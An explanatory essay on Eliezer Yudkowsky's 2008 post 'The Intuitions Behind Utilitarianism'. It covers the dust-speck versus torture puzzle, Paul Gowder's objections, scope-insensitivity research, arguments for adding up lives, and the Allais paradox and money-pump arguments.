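# Yudkowsky's "The 'Intuitions' Behind 'Utilitarianism'": how moral intuitions are made to support adding up lives

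## The dispute behind the post, and what "intuition" and "utilitarianism" mean in it

*The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* is a short essay in moral philosophy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He published it on 28 January 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human thinking whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. Utilitarianism is the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on the total good and harm it produces, with everyone's good and harm counting equally. Yudkowsky defends the utilitarian practice of adding up harms to different people and weighting them by probability. A critic had said that this practice rests on unargued intuitions. Yudkowsky agrees that it rests on intuitions but denies that this is a weakness.

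### The dust-speck puzzle

The dispute began three months earlier, on 30 October 2007, when Yudkowsky posted *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. He asked readers to choose between two events, neither of which would happen to them. In one, a single person is horribly tortured for fifty years. In the other, each of 3^^^3 people gets a speck of dust in the eye that irritates it for a fraction of a second, barely long enough to notice. He stipulated that the specks have no further effects, such as car crashes.

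The number 3^^^3 is written in the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the stacking, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. A tower of four threes already exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, though Yudkowsky reckons one could still write it out in digits on 100 square kilometres of paper. A tower of five exceeds a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), the number he and his critic mostly used when they resumed the argument in January.

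He picked a number this large so that nobody would have to work out how many specks equal a torture. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *How bad is the torture option?*, estimates the number anyway. It assumes that a person has ten moments of awareness a second and that a moment of torture is 2^19, or 524,288, times as bad as a speck. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, or 16 billion moments (the post gives one and a half billion, apparently the number of seconds), so the whole torture is as bad as roughly 8 × 10^15 specks. Even if both assumptions were wrong by a factor of a trillion, 3^^^3 would still be far larger than the result. But the calculation also assumes that specks in different people's eyes add up to something, which most of the people who chose the specks denied.

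Yudkowsky ended the puzzle by calling the answer obvious, without saying what it was. His answer was the torture. "If the thing being multiplied by 3^^^3 is bad, it loses," he wrote in a later comment. The case has become a standard example used against utilitarianism, and people still argue over it. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends Yudkowsky's side. He quotes the critic Émile Torres, who holds that most philosophers would vehemently object to the conclusion, and calls Torres's account "extremely misleading".

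### Gowder's objections

Paul Gowder, who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, was among the puzzle's most persistent critics. In the comments Gowder argued that the torture answer looks obvious only to people who already hold three claims:

- Pleasure and pain add up without difficulty across times, places and persons.
- All pleasures and pains lie on one scale, so that for any amount of one kind of pain, some amount of any other kind matches or exceeds it.
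- We ought to choose the world with more pleasure and less pain.

He said that each of these claims is hotly contested and that almost nobody who has thought seriously about the questions believes all three. Another commenter with training in moral philosophy disputed that so few people believe them all, and pointed out that one can reach the torture answer through a chain of small comparisons, without starting from a theory of pain.

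Of the three claims, the one about choosing more pleasure is stronger than Yudkowsky needs. Somebody who thinks that friendship or music has value beyond the pleasure it gives can still hold that enough specks outweigh a torture, as Yudkowsky does, who insists elsewhere that human values are complex. The claim about adding across persons matters far more to the puzzle, and Gowder used his own examples to attack it. He wrote that slapping a hundred people once each is a series of slaps, while slapping one person a hundred times is a beating. He did not think that any number of specks, spread over many people, would add up to even one stubbed toe. Yet when another reader replaced the specks with unwilling nipple piercings, Gowder found that some number of those did add up to fifty years of torture, and wondered why his intuition differed there. So he accepted adding harms across persons in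 some cases but not for specks, and had no ready account of what separated the two.

Gowder then made a more general argument in his own post, *Who Told You Moral Questions Would be Easy?* Yudkowsky had called it irrational to cling to comfortable moral absolutes in defiance of expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Gowder replied that this assumes, without proof, that morality contains some quantity to maximize. He suggested that there may be no procedure that settles every moral question. His example was Jean-Paul Sartre's young man in wartime France, who must either stay with his mother or join the Resistance, and whom many people think blameworthy whatever he does. Gowder also objected to the word "comfortable", because it is painful to hold that one must not torture a terrorist even to find a hidden nuclear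 bomb.

The charge that Yudkowsky took up in January comes from a later post, *Knowing your argumentative limitations*, which Gowder wrote in response to "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky's essay about gambles with lives. Gowder doubted that Yudkowsky had shown that utilitarianism (P) and the intuition that the specks are the lesser evil (Q) cannot both be true. But even if Yudkowsky had shown this, the result would have the form "not P, or not Q". A reader who is sure of P may infer that Q is false, and a reader who is sure of Q may infer, just as validly, that P is false. Philosophers say that one man's modus ponens (inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A") is another man's modus tollens (inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B").

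To break the tie, one needs an outside reason to trust P more than Q. Gowder thought that most utilitarians have none, because they arrived at their view through intuitions about cases (better that one person die than five) or about the rule itself (of course we should maximize pleasure over pain). The judgement about the specks also comes from intuition, so it and the utilitarian view are "on equal footing". In the comments on the original puzzle, he had asked whether we can turn the principle of maximizing welfare against our judgements about cases if the best argument for it is a generalization from those judgements.

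Sometimes we can surely reject a few intuitions because they conflict with many others, just as a scientist who fits a curve to a hundred readings may throw out two that lie far from it. Gowder anticipated this reply. He answered that it works only if the strengths of intuitions can be summed, which is not obvious, and that he could supply many more cases in which intuition goes against the utilitarian. Those answers seem fair, but his premise that the reasons for P and for Q are *identical* is weaker. Two beliefs may both start from intuition while only one holds up under checking, just as two witnesses may both rely on their eyesight while one of them stood much closer. Yudkowsky's reply addresses this premise.

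### Intuition as building material

Yudkowsky reports the charge that utilitarianism and the preference for a googolplex specks over the torture both depend on intuition, and that he has failed to argue for the utilitarian intuitions he appeals to. His 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* includes a slightly edited version of *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, which replaces the specks and the torture with a googolplex "trivial inconveniences" and "one atrocity".

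Yudkowsky accepts "intuition" as a term of art for a "cognitive building block". Both quick perceptions and long chains of reasoning consist of intuitions in this sense. An algebra proof contains many, one wherever the reader finds that a step has to be right. This sense is broader than the usual one, in which an intuition is a quick verdict reached without reasons, as opposed to the conclusion of an argument.

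He brings this out with three illustrations. First, a mind stripped of every intuition would be a rock rather than an ideal philosopher free of prejudice, because it would have nothing to reason with and no reason to prefer any outcome to another. Second, a mind that kept its intuitions about particular cases but lost the reflective ones, which concern how to handle the others, would be "a grunting caveperson running in circles". It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without sensing that anything was wrong. The third illustration is modus ponens, the rule that Gowder had used as neutral ground. Yudkowsky counts this as an intuition too, but one that still looks like a good idea after people have written it out formally, reflected on it and followed up its consequences.

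Yudkowsky describes morality as a project of "renormalizing intuition", but he does not explain the metaphor. In probability theory, to renormalize is to rescale a set of numbers so that they again add up to one, and he presumably means that intuitions must likewise be adjusted until they fit together. These include intuitions about which things are desirable, which actions are right, how to settle conflicts between intuitions, and how to draw general principles out of particular ones.

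This answers Gowder's claim of equal footing, in outline. Two views can both come from intuition without being equally well supported, because some intuitions survive correction by the rest and others do not. Yudkowsky still has to show that the preference for the specks is one that fails, which does not follow from the definition. A defender of the specks may reply that his intuition has survived reflection, and that the intuition in favour of adding is the one that led to an absurd result. Deciding which of the two should give way also relies on intuition.

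In the comments, one reader said that Yudkowsky simply had two intuitions, a liking for what feels good and a liking for mathematical proportion, and that the second was stronger. Yudkowsky replied that one of his intuitions was that he wanted to save as many lives as possible. The other, he said, was a compound, a reasoned judgement that with limited resources he could not do this by any method of choosing that doesn't involve adding. Another reader thought that renormalizing sounded like a coherence theory of truth, on which beliefs are true if they fit together, and objected that a set of beliefs can be perfectly consistent and bear no relation to reality. That objection is hard to answer from within the essay, because Yudkowsky sets aside questions about the nature of morality at the start, on the grounds that his past thinking about them had been "worse than useless".

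Moral philosophers had described something like this procedure long before Yudkowsky. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls called it reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* discusses among the methodological challenges to moral knowledge. A person starts with considered judgements, those made calmly and with nothing to gain, looks for principles that account for them, and revises the principles or the judgements until they agree. Yudkowsky's version differs in two ways. He includes the rules of inference among the intuitions under review, and he is readier to discard a whole class of judgements about cases once psychology has explained them as a failure to register quantity, as with the donors who gave more to save one sick child than to save eight. The second difference is one of degree, since the wider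 forms of reflective equilibrium also take scientific findings into account. More importantly, correcting intuitions against one another does not lead everyone to addition. Rawls used his method to reach principles of justice that he offered as a rival to utilitarianism, and he objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they add.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, is closer to Yudkowsky in his conclusions but further from him in method. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he too based utilitarianism on intuitions, but the ones he trusted were self-evident axioms. One of them is that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Sidgwick tested proposed axioms for clear terms, self-evidence that lasts through careful reflection, consistency with the other axioms, and agreement among competent judges.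 In Yudkowsky's account, modus ponens passes a similar test. But Sidgwick thought that a person who properly understands an axiom can see that it is true, and Yudkowsky gives no intuition that status. It is not unusual for utilitarians today to say openly that they rely on intuition. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Three ways of rejecting moral intuitions* (2015), says that intuition has done more than any fondness for simple theories to make him roughly a utilitarian.

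### Seven things "utilitarianism" might mean

Yudkowsky reasonably complained in turn that Gowder never said what he meant by "utilitarianism". Gowder's examples suggest the classical doctrine that we should maximize pleasure over pain, but he remarked that utilitarianism is a lot more complicated than Yudkowsky's arguments allowed. Yudkowsky listed seven statements that the word might cover and said where he stood on each.

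| | Statement, in plain words | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good consequences alone settle which acts are right. | Unsure of the wording |
| 2 | Whether an act deserves praise depends on whether the person had good grounds to expect good consequences. | True, with a reservation |
| 3 | A possible harm counts in proportion to its probability, so a 50% chance of it counts exactly half as much. | Accepts |
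| 4 | Virtuous acts always amount to maximizing expected utility under some utility function. | Rejects |
| 5 | Two harmful events are worse than one. | Accepts |
| 6 | The same harm to two separate people, with no interaction between the cases, is exactly twice as bad as to one. | Accepts |
| 7 | However much worse harm A is than harm B, some chance of A is small enough to be preferable to B for certain. | Accepts |

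Statements 1 and 2 lead to different judgments when an act has unexpected results. For example, a doctor prescribes the right drug on the evidence, and the patient dies of an allergy nobody could have known about. The act was wrong judged by its results, but good given what the doctor had reason to expect. Yudkowsky's reservation about the second statement is that it is "rather solipsistic and selfish", because he thinks people should not be worrying about whether they deserve praise.

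Statement 5 allows a view that statement 6 rules out, that each further speck counts half as much as the one before. On this view, two specks are worse than one, and three are worse than two, but the total never reaches twice the badness of the first. Someone who believes this can still prefer any number of specks to the torture.

Statements 3, 6 and 7 together imply that some number of specks is worse than the torture. Let s be the badness of one speck and T the badness of the torture. By statement 7, there is some probability p, greater than zero, at which a chance p of the torture is preferable to a certain speck. By statement 3, that chance has badness pT, so pT is less than s, and T is less than s/p. By statement 6, n specks have badness ns, which exceeds T once n reaches 1/p. If someone would accept a 1 in 10^20 chance of the torture to avoid one speck, the three statements commit them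 to saying that 10^20 specks are worse than the torture, and 3^^^3 is vastly more than that. Anyone who accepts the reasoning but rejects the result has to give up one of the three statements.

Two of the seven statements correspond closely to claims that Gowder had called contested. Statement 6 is the claim that harms add across persons, and statement 7 comes close to the claim that all harms lie on one scale. Yudkowsky openly accepts both. None of the seven mentions pleasure or happiness, so none corresponds to Gowder's remaining claim. To that extent, Yudkowsky and Gowder were arguing about different doctrines.

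A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … over its possible outcomes, where each p is an outcome's probability and each u is its utility. Yudkowsky rejects statement 4 ("not 4") without giving a reason. A commenter asked what he multiplies when he multiplies, if not some function of the consequences, and concluded that he at least acts as if he believed the statement.

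Yudkowsky's rejection of statement 4 is hard to interpret because "some utility function" is so permissive. Even a man who rigidly keeps his promises maximizes expected utility if the function assigns 1 to every course of events in which he keeps them and 0 to all others. So Yudkowsky can hardly mean only that good people sometimes care about things other than welfare. He may have objected to the word "virtuous". The statements he accepts are about how bad outcomes and risks are, and someone can accept all of them and still think that fallible people should not always act on their own calculations. The title of the next essay in the book, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", fits that reading. But a person who does better by keeping to rules than by calculating may still be maximizing expected utility, knowingly or not, and then statement 4 would be true of that person.

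## Scope insensitivity and the case for adding up lives

Yudkowsky uses psychology to explain why he trusts the intuition in favour of adding and distrusts the one in favour of the specks. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a good or a harm almost the same however many people or things it affects. *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* treats it as evidence that quick moral reactions leave out quantity. The worst case Yudkowsky had heard of was an Israeli experiment in which people gave more to save one sick child than to save eight.

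### One child against eight

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov ran several versions of this experiment. The best known is in their 2005 paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*. They told each of 153 students, who had just earned 20 shekels in an unrelated study, about either one child or eight children who would die unless donors soon raised money for a new drug. The amount needed was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. Some students also saw names, ages and a photograph. The students could put any sum in a sealed envelope, and the experimenters gave the money to a charity for children with cancer.

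Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, used the same story in three more studies, two of which asked only what people would be willing to give. The averages, in shekels, were these:

| Participants | Money | One child, with picture | Eight children, with picture | One child, no details | Eight children, no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | real | 10.71 | 5.03 | 6.59 | 8.17 |
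| 247 | hypothetical | 83.90 | 43.48 | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| 112 | hypothetical | 52.9 | 29.9 | 36.1 | 45.4 |
| 78 | real | 6.37 | 3.22 | – | – |

The single child received more than the group only when donors could see a face. Without pictures, the group received slightly more in two of the three studies that tested this. In the largest study, giving a name and an age without a picture did not produce a reliable difference. Kogut and Ritov attribute the effect to emotion. In the study with 78 people, students who saw one pictured child reported more distress than students who saw eight (5.66 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale), though not more sympathy.

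Eight families who need 1.5 million shekels between them need much less each, so donors might give them less because they think the families could manage without help. Kogut and Ritov tested this by asking another 166 students how likely it was that the money would be found, and the answers hardly differed between conditions. They also asked 67 students about a version with the same cost per child, 200,000 shekels for one and 1.6 million for eight. The single child still attracted more money, 38.62 shekels compared with 27.85.

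The effect has not held up well since. In 2019 other researchers repeated the 112-person study with 2,003 Americans recruited online, and in 2024 they published results for the 1,835 who remained after exclusions. Participants imagined having earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. They offered about $3 on average, whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not they saw pictures. The number of children explained about 0.2% of the variation in the answers. The $5 limit made the test somewhat insensitive, because many people offered the full amount and could not have offered more for eight children. Still, it is now doubtful that one child attracts more money than eight.

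But the Americans did not offer noticeably more for eight children either. This is ordinary scope insensitivity, which Yudkowsky can still use, but he loses his most striking case. He wrote that once you realize "the brain can't multiply by eight", the other examples stop looking like moral insights. Giving less to save more people is hard to defend, but giving $3 in both cases is easier, since $3 may be what the donor thinks he can spare.

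### Lakes, birds and wilderness

Yudkowsky also writes that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, but the areas are in four western US states. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) attributes the figure to a 1993 survey in which Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard questioned residents of those states. The preceding sentence in that paper is about polluted lakes in Ontario, and Yudkowsky, who had no internet access when he wrote the post, probably confused the two examples.

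The figure is open to dispute. It comes from contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask people what they would pay for a public good that nobody sells. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) argues that careful surveys usually find people willing to pay more for more of a good. In another study from the same Exxon-sponsored volume as the 28% figure, respondents offered an average of $28.54 for one large wilderness area and $78.90 for all 57. Carson also read the original graph for the Ontario lakes and found that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes than for those in one small region, though nobody had tested the difference statistically.

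Even so, $78.90 is less than three times the $28.54 for the single area, which held only about a tenth of the land. Someone who already has one protected wilderness to enjoy may reasonably care less about the next, so this does not make the respondents irrational. Human lives are a better test, since one person's survival is no substitute for another's. Kahneman and colleagues report that when Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene multiplied the number of lives saved by ten, it had no effect on what people would pay.

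In one survey, people offered $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues explain such results by "valuation by prototype", meaning that people pictured one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and their feeling about that picture set the price. Drawing attention to the quantity helps a little, but people then add it on as one more feature when they should multiply by it.

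### Is it an error?

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that this evidence counts against scope insensitivity only if utilitarianism is already right. The objection repeats Gowder's modus tollens, since someone who trusts the insensitive reactions can reject utilitarianism instead. In the opening post of a LessWrong thread, *is scope insensitivity really a brain error*, the writer makes a similar complaint. The writer accepts that the phenomenon exists but questions whether it is fair to call it a "systematic human brain error".

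How much this objection weakens Yudkowsky's argument depends on the case. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes a study in which students gave stronger support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 people at risk than others gave to a measure that would save 150 people. Even a measure that would save 85% of the 150, or about 128 people, got more support than the one that would save all 150. We can call this a mistake without assuming that lives add up, as long as we assume that saving more people is not worse. The same goes for giving less to eight children than to one.

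Paying the same to save 5,000 lives as to save 50,000 is a mistake only if saving more people is better, which most critics of utilitarianism would also grant. But calling it a mistake to value 50,000 lives at three times as much as 5,000 assumes that value is proportional to number, which Gowder and others dispute. Their objection is therefore right about the case that matters most for the dust specks argument.

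Yudkowsky argues against the donors by *reductio*. If other children's good fortune made one child's less valuable, it would be hard to see why anyone should help that child, given the billions of others in the world. He asks how 1,329,342,410 happy children could be significantly better than 1,329,342,409, while 1,329,342,417 is somewhat worse than 1,329,342,410. Presumably none of the donors believed this. Each saw either one child or eight, so nobody compared the two and preferred to help only one.

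A defender of Yudkowsky can therefore say that people don't endorse the pattern once they see it. Kogut and Ritov came close to testing this in a second experiment with 185 students, some of whom saw one child and a group of seven others side by side.

- Of 62 students who had to choose between the two, 43 chose the group and 19 the single child, though about a third of the 62 gave no money.
- Another 62 were free to give to either or both. They gave 2.45 shekels to the child and 3.04 to the group on average, which is not a significant difference. Of the 37 who gave anything, 20 gave the same amount to each.

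Seeing both cases together removed the preference for the single child, as the defender would expect, but it did not lead people to value seven children seven times as much as one. When they could divide their money, the most common choice was to split it evenly between the single child and the group, which gives each child in the group a seventh of what the single child gets. Students who saw both cases also gave less in total than students who saw only the single child.

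In other experiments, people seem to remain insensitive to scope even when they can compare the cases. Slovic reports a study that asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents raised their requirement as the number at risk grew, which suggests that they answered for both diseases and saw nothing wrong with the difference. They may have been thinking about the share of the problem solved. Yudkowsky can reply that a patient who lives doesn't care what share of the sufferers was saved with him, but that is a further moral argument rather than a psychological finding.

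Peter Singer drew a more radical conclusion from research on moral intuition in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). His main evidence was Joshua Greene's brain-imaging work on dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Most people refuse, although they would pull a switch that diverts the trolley onto one person. Singer thought that the refusal came from an evolved emotional response to close-up violence, and that a moral theory need not fit it. He therefore rejected reflective equilibrium insofar as it treats such reactions as data. He allowed that a wide enough version could reject them all, but said it would then no longer be a distinctive method.

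Yudkowsky still tests moral intuitions against one another, which seems safer than Singer's approach. Singer discounts intuitions that evolution explains, but he has to exempt the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. He suggests that this judgement may have a rational basis, and a critic can ask why evolution doesn't explain it too. Yudkowsky only needs the judgement to hold up against people's other judgements, whatever its origin.

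### From wanting more to adding up

If psychology cannot show that value is proportional to number, Yudkowsky needs another argument, and his post contains two. In one, he considers what the wish to save as many lives as possible implies for someone who acts more than once. Suppose you have $100. You can spend $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives each, or all $100 on one effort that saves 50,000. The five efforts save 25,000 people in total, so anyone who would rather save 50,000 than 25,000 should choose the single effort.

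A person who judges each effort separately, and is less sensitive to large numbers, will choose wrongly between five efforts that each save 5,000 lives and one that saves 50,000. Suppose they value each effort at the square root of the lives it saves. Each small effort is then worth √5,000, or about 71, and all five are worth about 354. The large effort is worth √50,000, or about 224. This person picks the five small efforts and saves 25,000 fewer people.

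But if he takes the square root of the grand total instead, the five efforts are worth √25,000, or 158, against 224 for the large one, and he chooses correctly. Anybody whose valuation always rises with the total, however slowly, would do the same. The example shows that we should count lives across all our choices together, but not that twice as many lives are worth twice as much. A critic can accept it and still give each additional dust speck half the weight of the one before.

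Yudkowsky's other argument is that the value of saving one life does not depend on how many other lives exist, on this planet or elsewhere, or on how well they are going. As he puts it, "3 = 1 + 1 + 1, no matter what other quantities you add to both sides". Economists usually call this separability, and it could also be called background independence. It rules out valuing lives saved at the square root of their total number. On that valuation, the first hundred lives anyone saves are worth 10, but once people have saved a million, the next hundred are worth only 0.05. How hard a doctor should try would then depend on how many lives others had already saved.

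Together, the two arguments imply that the value of saving lives is proportional to the number saved, so proportionality need not be a separate assumption. Let V(n) be the value of saving n lives. By background independence, V(n) is the same whatever has happened elsewhere. Dividing one rescue into two smaller ones with the same survivors should not change its value, as the $100 example illustrates. So V(m + n) = V(m) + V(n), and therefore V(n) is n times V(1).

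The argument now depends on background independence, and the best reason to doubt it is equality. Raising one person's welfare from 50 to 60 on some scale removes an inequality if everyone else is at 60, but creates one if everyone else is at 50. An egalitarian thinks the benefit is worth more in the first case, so its value does depend on how the others fare. This view doesn't come from failing to register numbers, and it gives someone a principled reason to be more troubled by the torture, which leaves one person far worse off than everyone else, than by the specks, which irritate everyone equally.

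Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this. A defender can say it would be odd if the case for helping a child here depended on the welfare of people in a distant galaxy. The egalitarian may answer that only inequalities within one society matter, but then has to explain why inequalities between societies don't. An egalitarian who gives equality limited weight can still agree that *some* number of specks is worse than the torture.

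Slovic raises a different doubt. He considers it defensible to value every life equally, but also defensible to give large losses disproportionate weight because they threaten a community's survival. Yudkowsky can accommodate this more easily, because he claims only that two harms are exactly twice as bad as one when they do not interact. The destruction of a community is an additional harm that arises from the interaction of many deaths. Whether variety and boredom can be treated the same way is a question about the complexity of value.

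### What "exactly twice as bad" means

Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on the post, objected that the phrase "exactly twice as bad" has no clear meaning. Utility functions have no natural zero, so we can add a constant to every utility without changing any preference, but doing so changes their ratios. If the utility of nothing happening is 0, of one person being punched −1, and of two people being punched −2, then adding 10 to each gives 10, 9 and 8, and the utility of two people being punched is no longer twice that of one. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 °F and 50 °F.

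Yudkowsky replied by measuring how bad punches are in billionths of a chance of torture. Suppose that, to prevent one punch, it is worth running at most a one-in-a-billion risk that somebody is tortured. If it is worth running at most a two-in-a-billion risk to prevent punches to two people, then two punches are exactly twice as bad as one. This works because it compares differences from the case where nothing happens. Adding 10 to every utility in the example leaves the differences at 1 and 2, and multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change the ratio between the differences.

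So the claim is meaningful, but someone who would accept a risk of only one and a half in a billion to prevent both punches understands it and thinks it is false.

One reason to think that lives should be added up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that each person's preferences about risky prospects follow expected utility, that society's ranking of prospects does too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

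In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people gets a speck in the eye. In another, it decides whether both get a speck or neither does. Each person has a 50% chance of a speck either way, so if they care only about their own risk, both are indifferent between the lotteries, and by Harsanyi's assumption society must be indifferent too. Let b be the badness of one speck, whoever gets it, and B the badness of two. The first lottery has badness b for certain, and the second has expected badness B/2. Society's indifference means these are equal, so B = 2b.

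An egalitarian will object to the step from individuals to society. In the first lottery one person suffers and the other does not, while in the second they share the same fate. The egalitarian may think this difference matters even though neither person prefers one lottery to the other. The theorem also does not set the weight given to each person's utility. To get the utilitarian total, we must also assume that everyone counts equally and that we can measure different people's utilities on the same scale. Still, Harsanyi's premises do not mention adding, so the critic has something more definite to reject than "3 = 1 + 1 + 1".

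The philosopher John Taurek rejected adding up lives in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, so that all six have an equal chance. He argued that David would lose as much by dying as any one of the five would, and that no one person would suffer all five deaths. In his view, different people's losses do not combine into a larger loss, and five deaths are not simply worse than one from an impersonal point of view. The students who gave the same amount to one child and to seven may have reasoned similarly.

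Most people find Taurek's conclusion very hard to accept, especially when the numbers are large, since his reasoning would have us toss the same coin to choose between saving one person and saving a million. Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that we save the larger number because we give everyone's life equal weight. That seems right, but someone willing to toss the coin has not made a mistake in arithmetic. Yudkowsky's arguments give him no reason to change his mind, because they start from the wish to save as many lives as possible.

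## Probability, consistency, and whether some harms outrank any number of lesser ones

Yudkowsky also argues that anyone who tries to violate "utilitarianism" by refusing to add and multiply runs into paradoxes and circular preferences. He takes these as signs of incoherence more than of moral wrongness.

### One gamble, two descriptions

Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from "Circular Altruism", which his book includes in edited form as *Feeling Moral*. You can save 400 lives for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people, he reports, choose to save the 400. He calls this foolish because the gamble saves 450 lives on average (0.9 × 500). If 500 people are in danger, the same choice can be described as letting 100 people die for certain or taking a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do. Most people gamble when the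 choice is described this way.

Nobody can defend both answers, since the options are identical. But the reversal doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a person could become consistent by always taking the sure thing.

In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to gamble. He compares saving one of 1,000 drowning people, chosen at random, with a 1% chance of saving them all. The gamble raises each person's chance of living from 0.1% to 1%, so all of them would want it. In Yudkowsky's case, if the 400 people saved by the safe option are chosen at random, each of the 500 has an 80% chance of living under that option and a 90% chance under the gamble. The argument is weaker if we know who the 400 are, because the gamble would put them at risk. Carlsmith doubts that this knowledge should matter, since everyone would then have reason to pay to keep the rescuers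 from finding out.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that most people answer in a way expected utility does not allow. Yudkowsky's version, from January 2008, has easier numbers:

- 1A pays $24,000 for certain. 1B pays $27,000 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing.
- 2A pays $24,000 with probability 34%. 2B pays $27,000 with probability 33%.

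Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Yet choosing between 2A and 2B is the same as choosing between 1A and 1B with only a 34% chance of getting to play. Let U be the utility of a sum of money, with U($0) = 0:

- Preferring 1A means that U($24,000) > (33/34) × U($27,000).
- Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × U($24,000) > 0.33 × U($27,000), so 2A must be better than 2B.

This holds whatever the utilities are, so pointing out that extra money matters less to the rich doesn't help. Even Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, made the choices it forbids, according to Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). Savage later decided he had made a mistake.

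Yudkowsky thinks the pattern is another failure to multiply, and some evidence supports this. In an experiment reported in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the pattern disappeared when the experimenter listed one chance of a prize as two smaller chances of the same prize. Someone who values certainty on principle shouldn't change their choice because the same chances are listed differently.

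But a person could value certainty on principle. Lara Buchak defended this in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), arguing that people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. If a gamble has two outcomes, its value is that of the worse one plus r(p) times the difference between them, where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is the person's own weighting of chances. Someone who maximizes expected utility has r(p) = p. Suppose a person values every dollar equally but weights a 33/34 chance at 0.88, a 34% chance at 0.259 and a 33% chance at 0.25. Then 1B is worth $23,760, less than the certain $24,000, while 2B is worth $6,750 and 2A only $6,216, so this person makes Allais's choices.

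Buchak's view also distinguishes preferring a certain outcome from changing one's choice when the same options are described differently. Yudkowsky's example combines the two. Someone who weights a 90% chance at 0.75 values the gamble on 500 lives at 375 lives, so they choose to save 400 for certain. Counting deaths instead, the same person treats the gamble as equivalent to 125 deaths, so they accept 100 certain deaths. They make the same choice under both descriptions, so a person can save the 400 without contradiction.

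### Money pumps

Yudkowsky answers people who defend the Allais choices with a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to a person but together are certain to leave them worse off. At noon Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch decides at 12:05 whether the player gets 1A or 1B. The switch starts at A. Before noon the player is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B. He prefers 2B, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die shows 34 or less, he is then choosing between 1A and 1B. He prefers 1A, so he pays another penny to move the switch back. He gets the same result as if he had left the switch alone, but has lost one or two cents.

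A player who sees the later trade coming can avoid this by not making the first one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that a pump also work on people who know in advance what choices they will face. Yudkowsky's game meets this requirement if the player can set the switch for free at 12:05 but is offered the chance before noon to lock it at B for a penny. Before noon she prefers B but knows she will choose A later, so she pays for the lock. She could have had B for free by choosing it at 12:05. Buchak's risk-averse chooser would also pay.

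The Allais chooser could instead resolve to choose B and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson, who uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility, devotes a chapter to arguing against this reply. To keep her resolution at 12:05, she would have to turn down a certain $24,000, which she by then prefers, because of odds that no longer apply. Buchak's defenders can say that paying to bind one's later self is sometimes reasonable, as when a dieter pays extra for a small packet of biscuits. But the Allais chooser, unlike the dieter, does not expect to be weak later, only to have the preferences she endorses.

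Even if the money-pump arguments work, they concern one person's preferences about risk and do not require anyone to add harms across people. Someone who counts each further speck half as much as the one before, and so always prefers the specks to the torture, can still maximize expected utility and avoid circular preferences. He rejects background independence, which may be a moral mistake, but it doesn't expose him to a money pump.

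In the comments on *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Neel Krishnaswami said that consistency favours a limit on utility, because a set of bets can guarantee a loss to anyone whose utilities have no upper bound. Another reader accepted such a limit for one person's utility but not for the total across a population. The bets work the same way in both cases, so treating them differently needs a moral argument.

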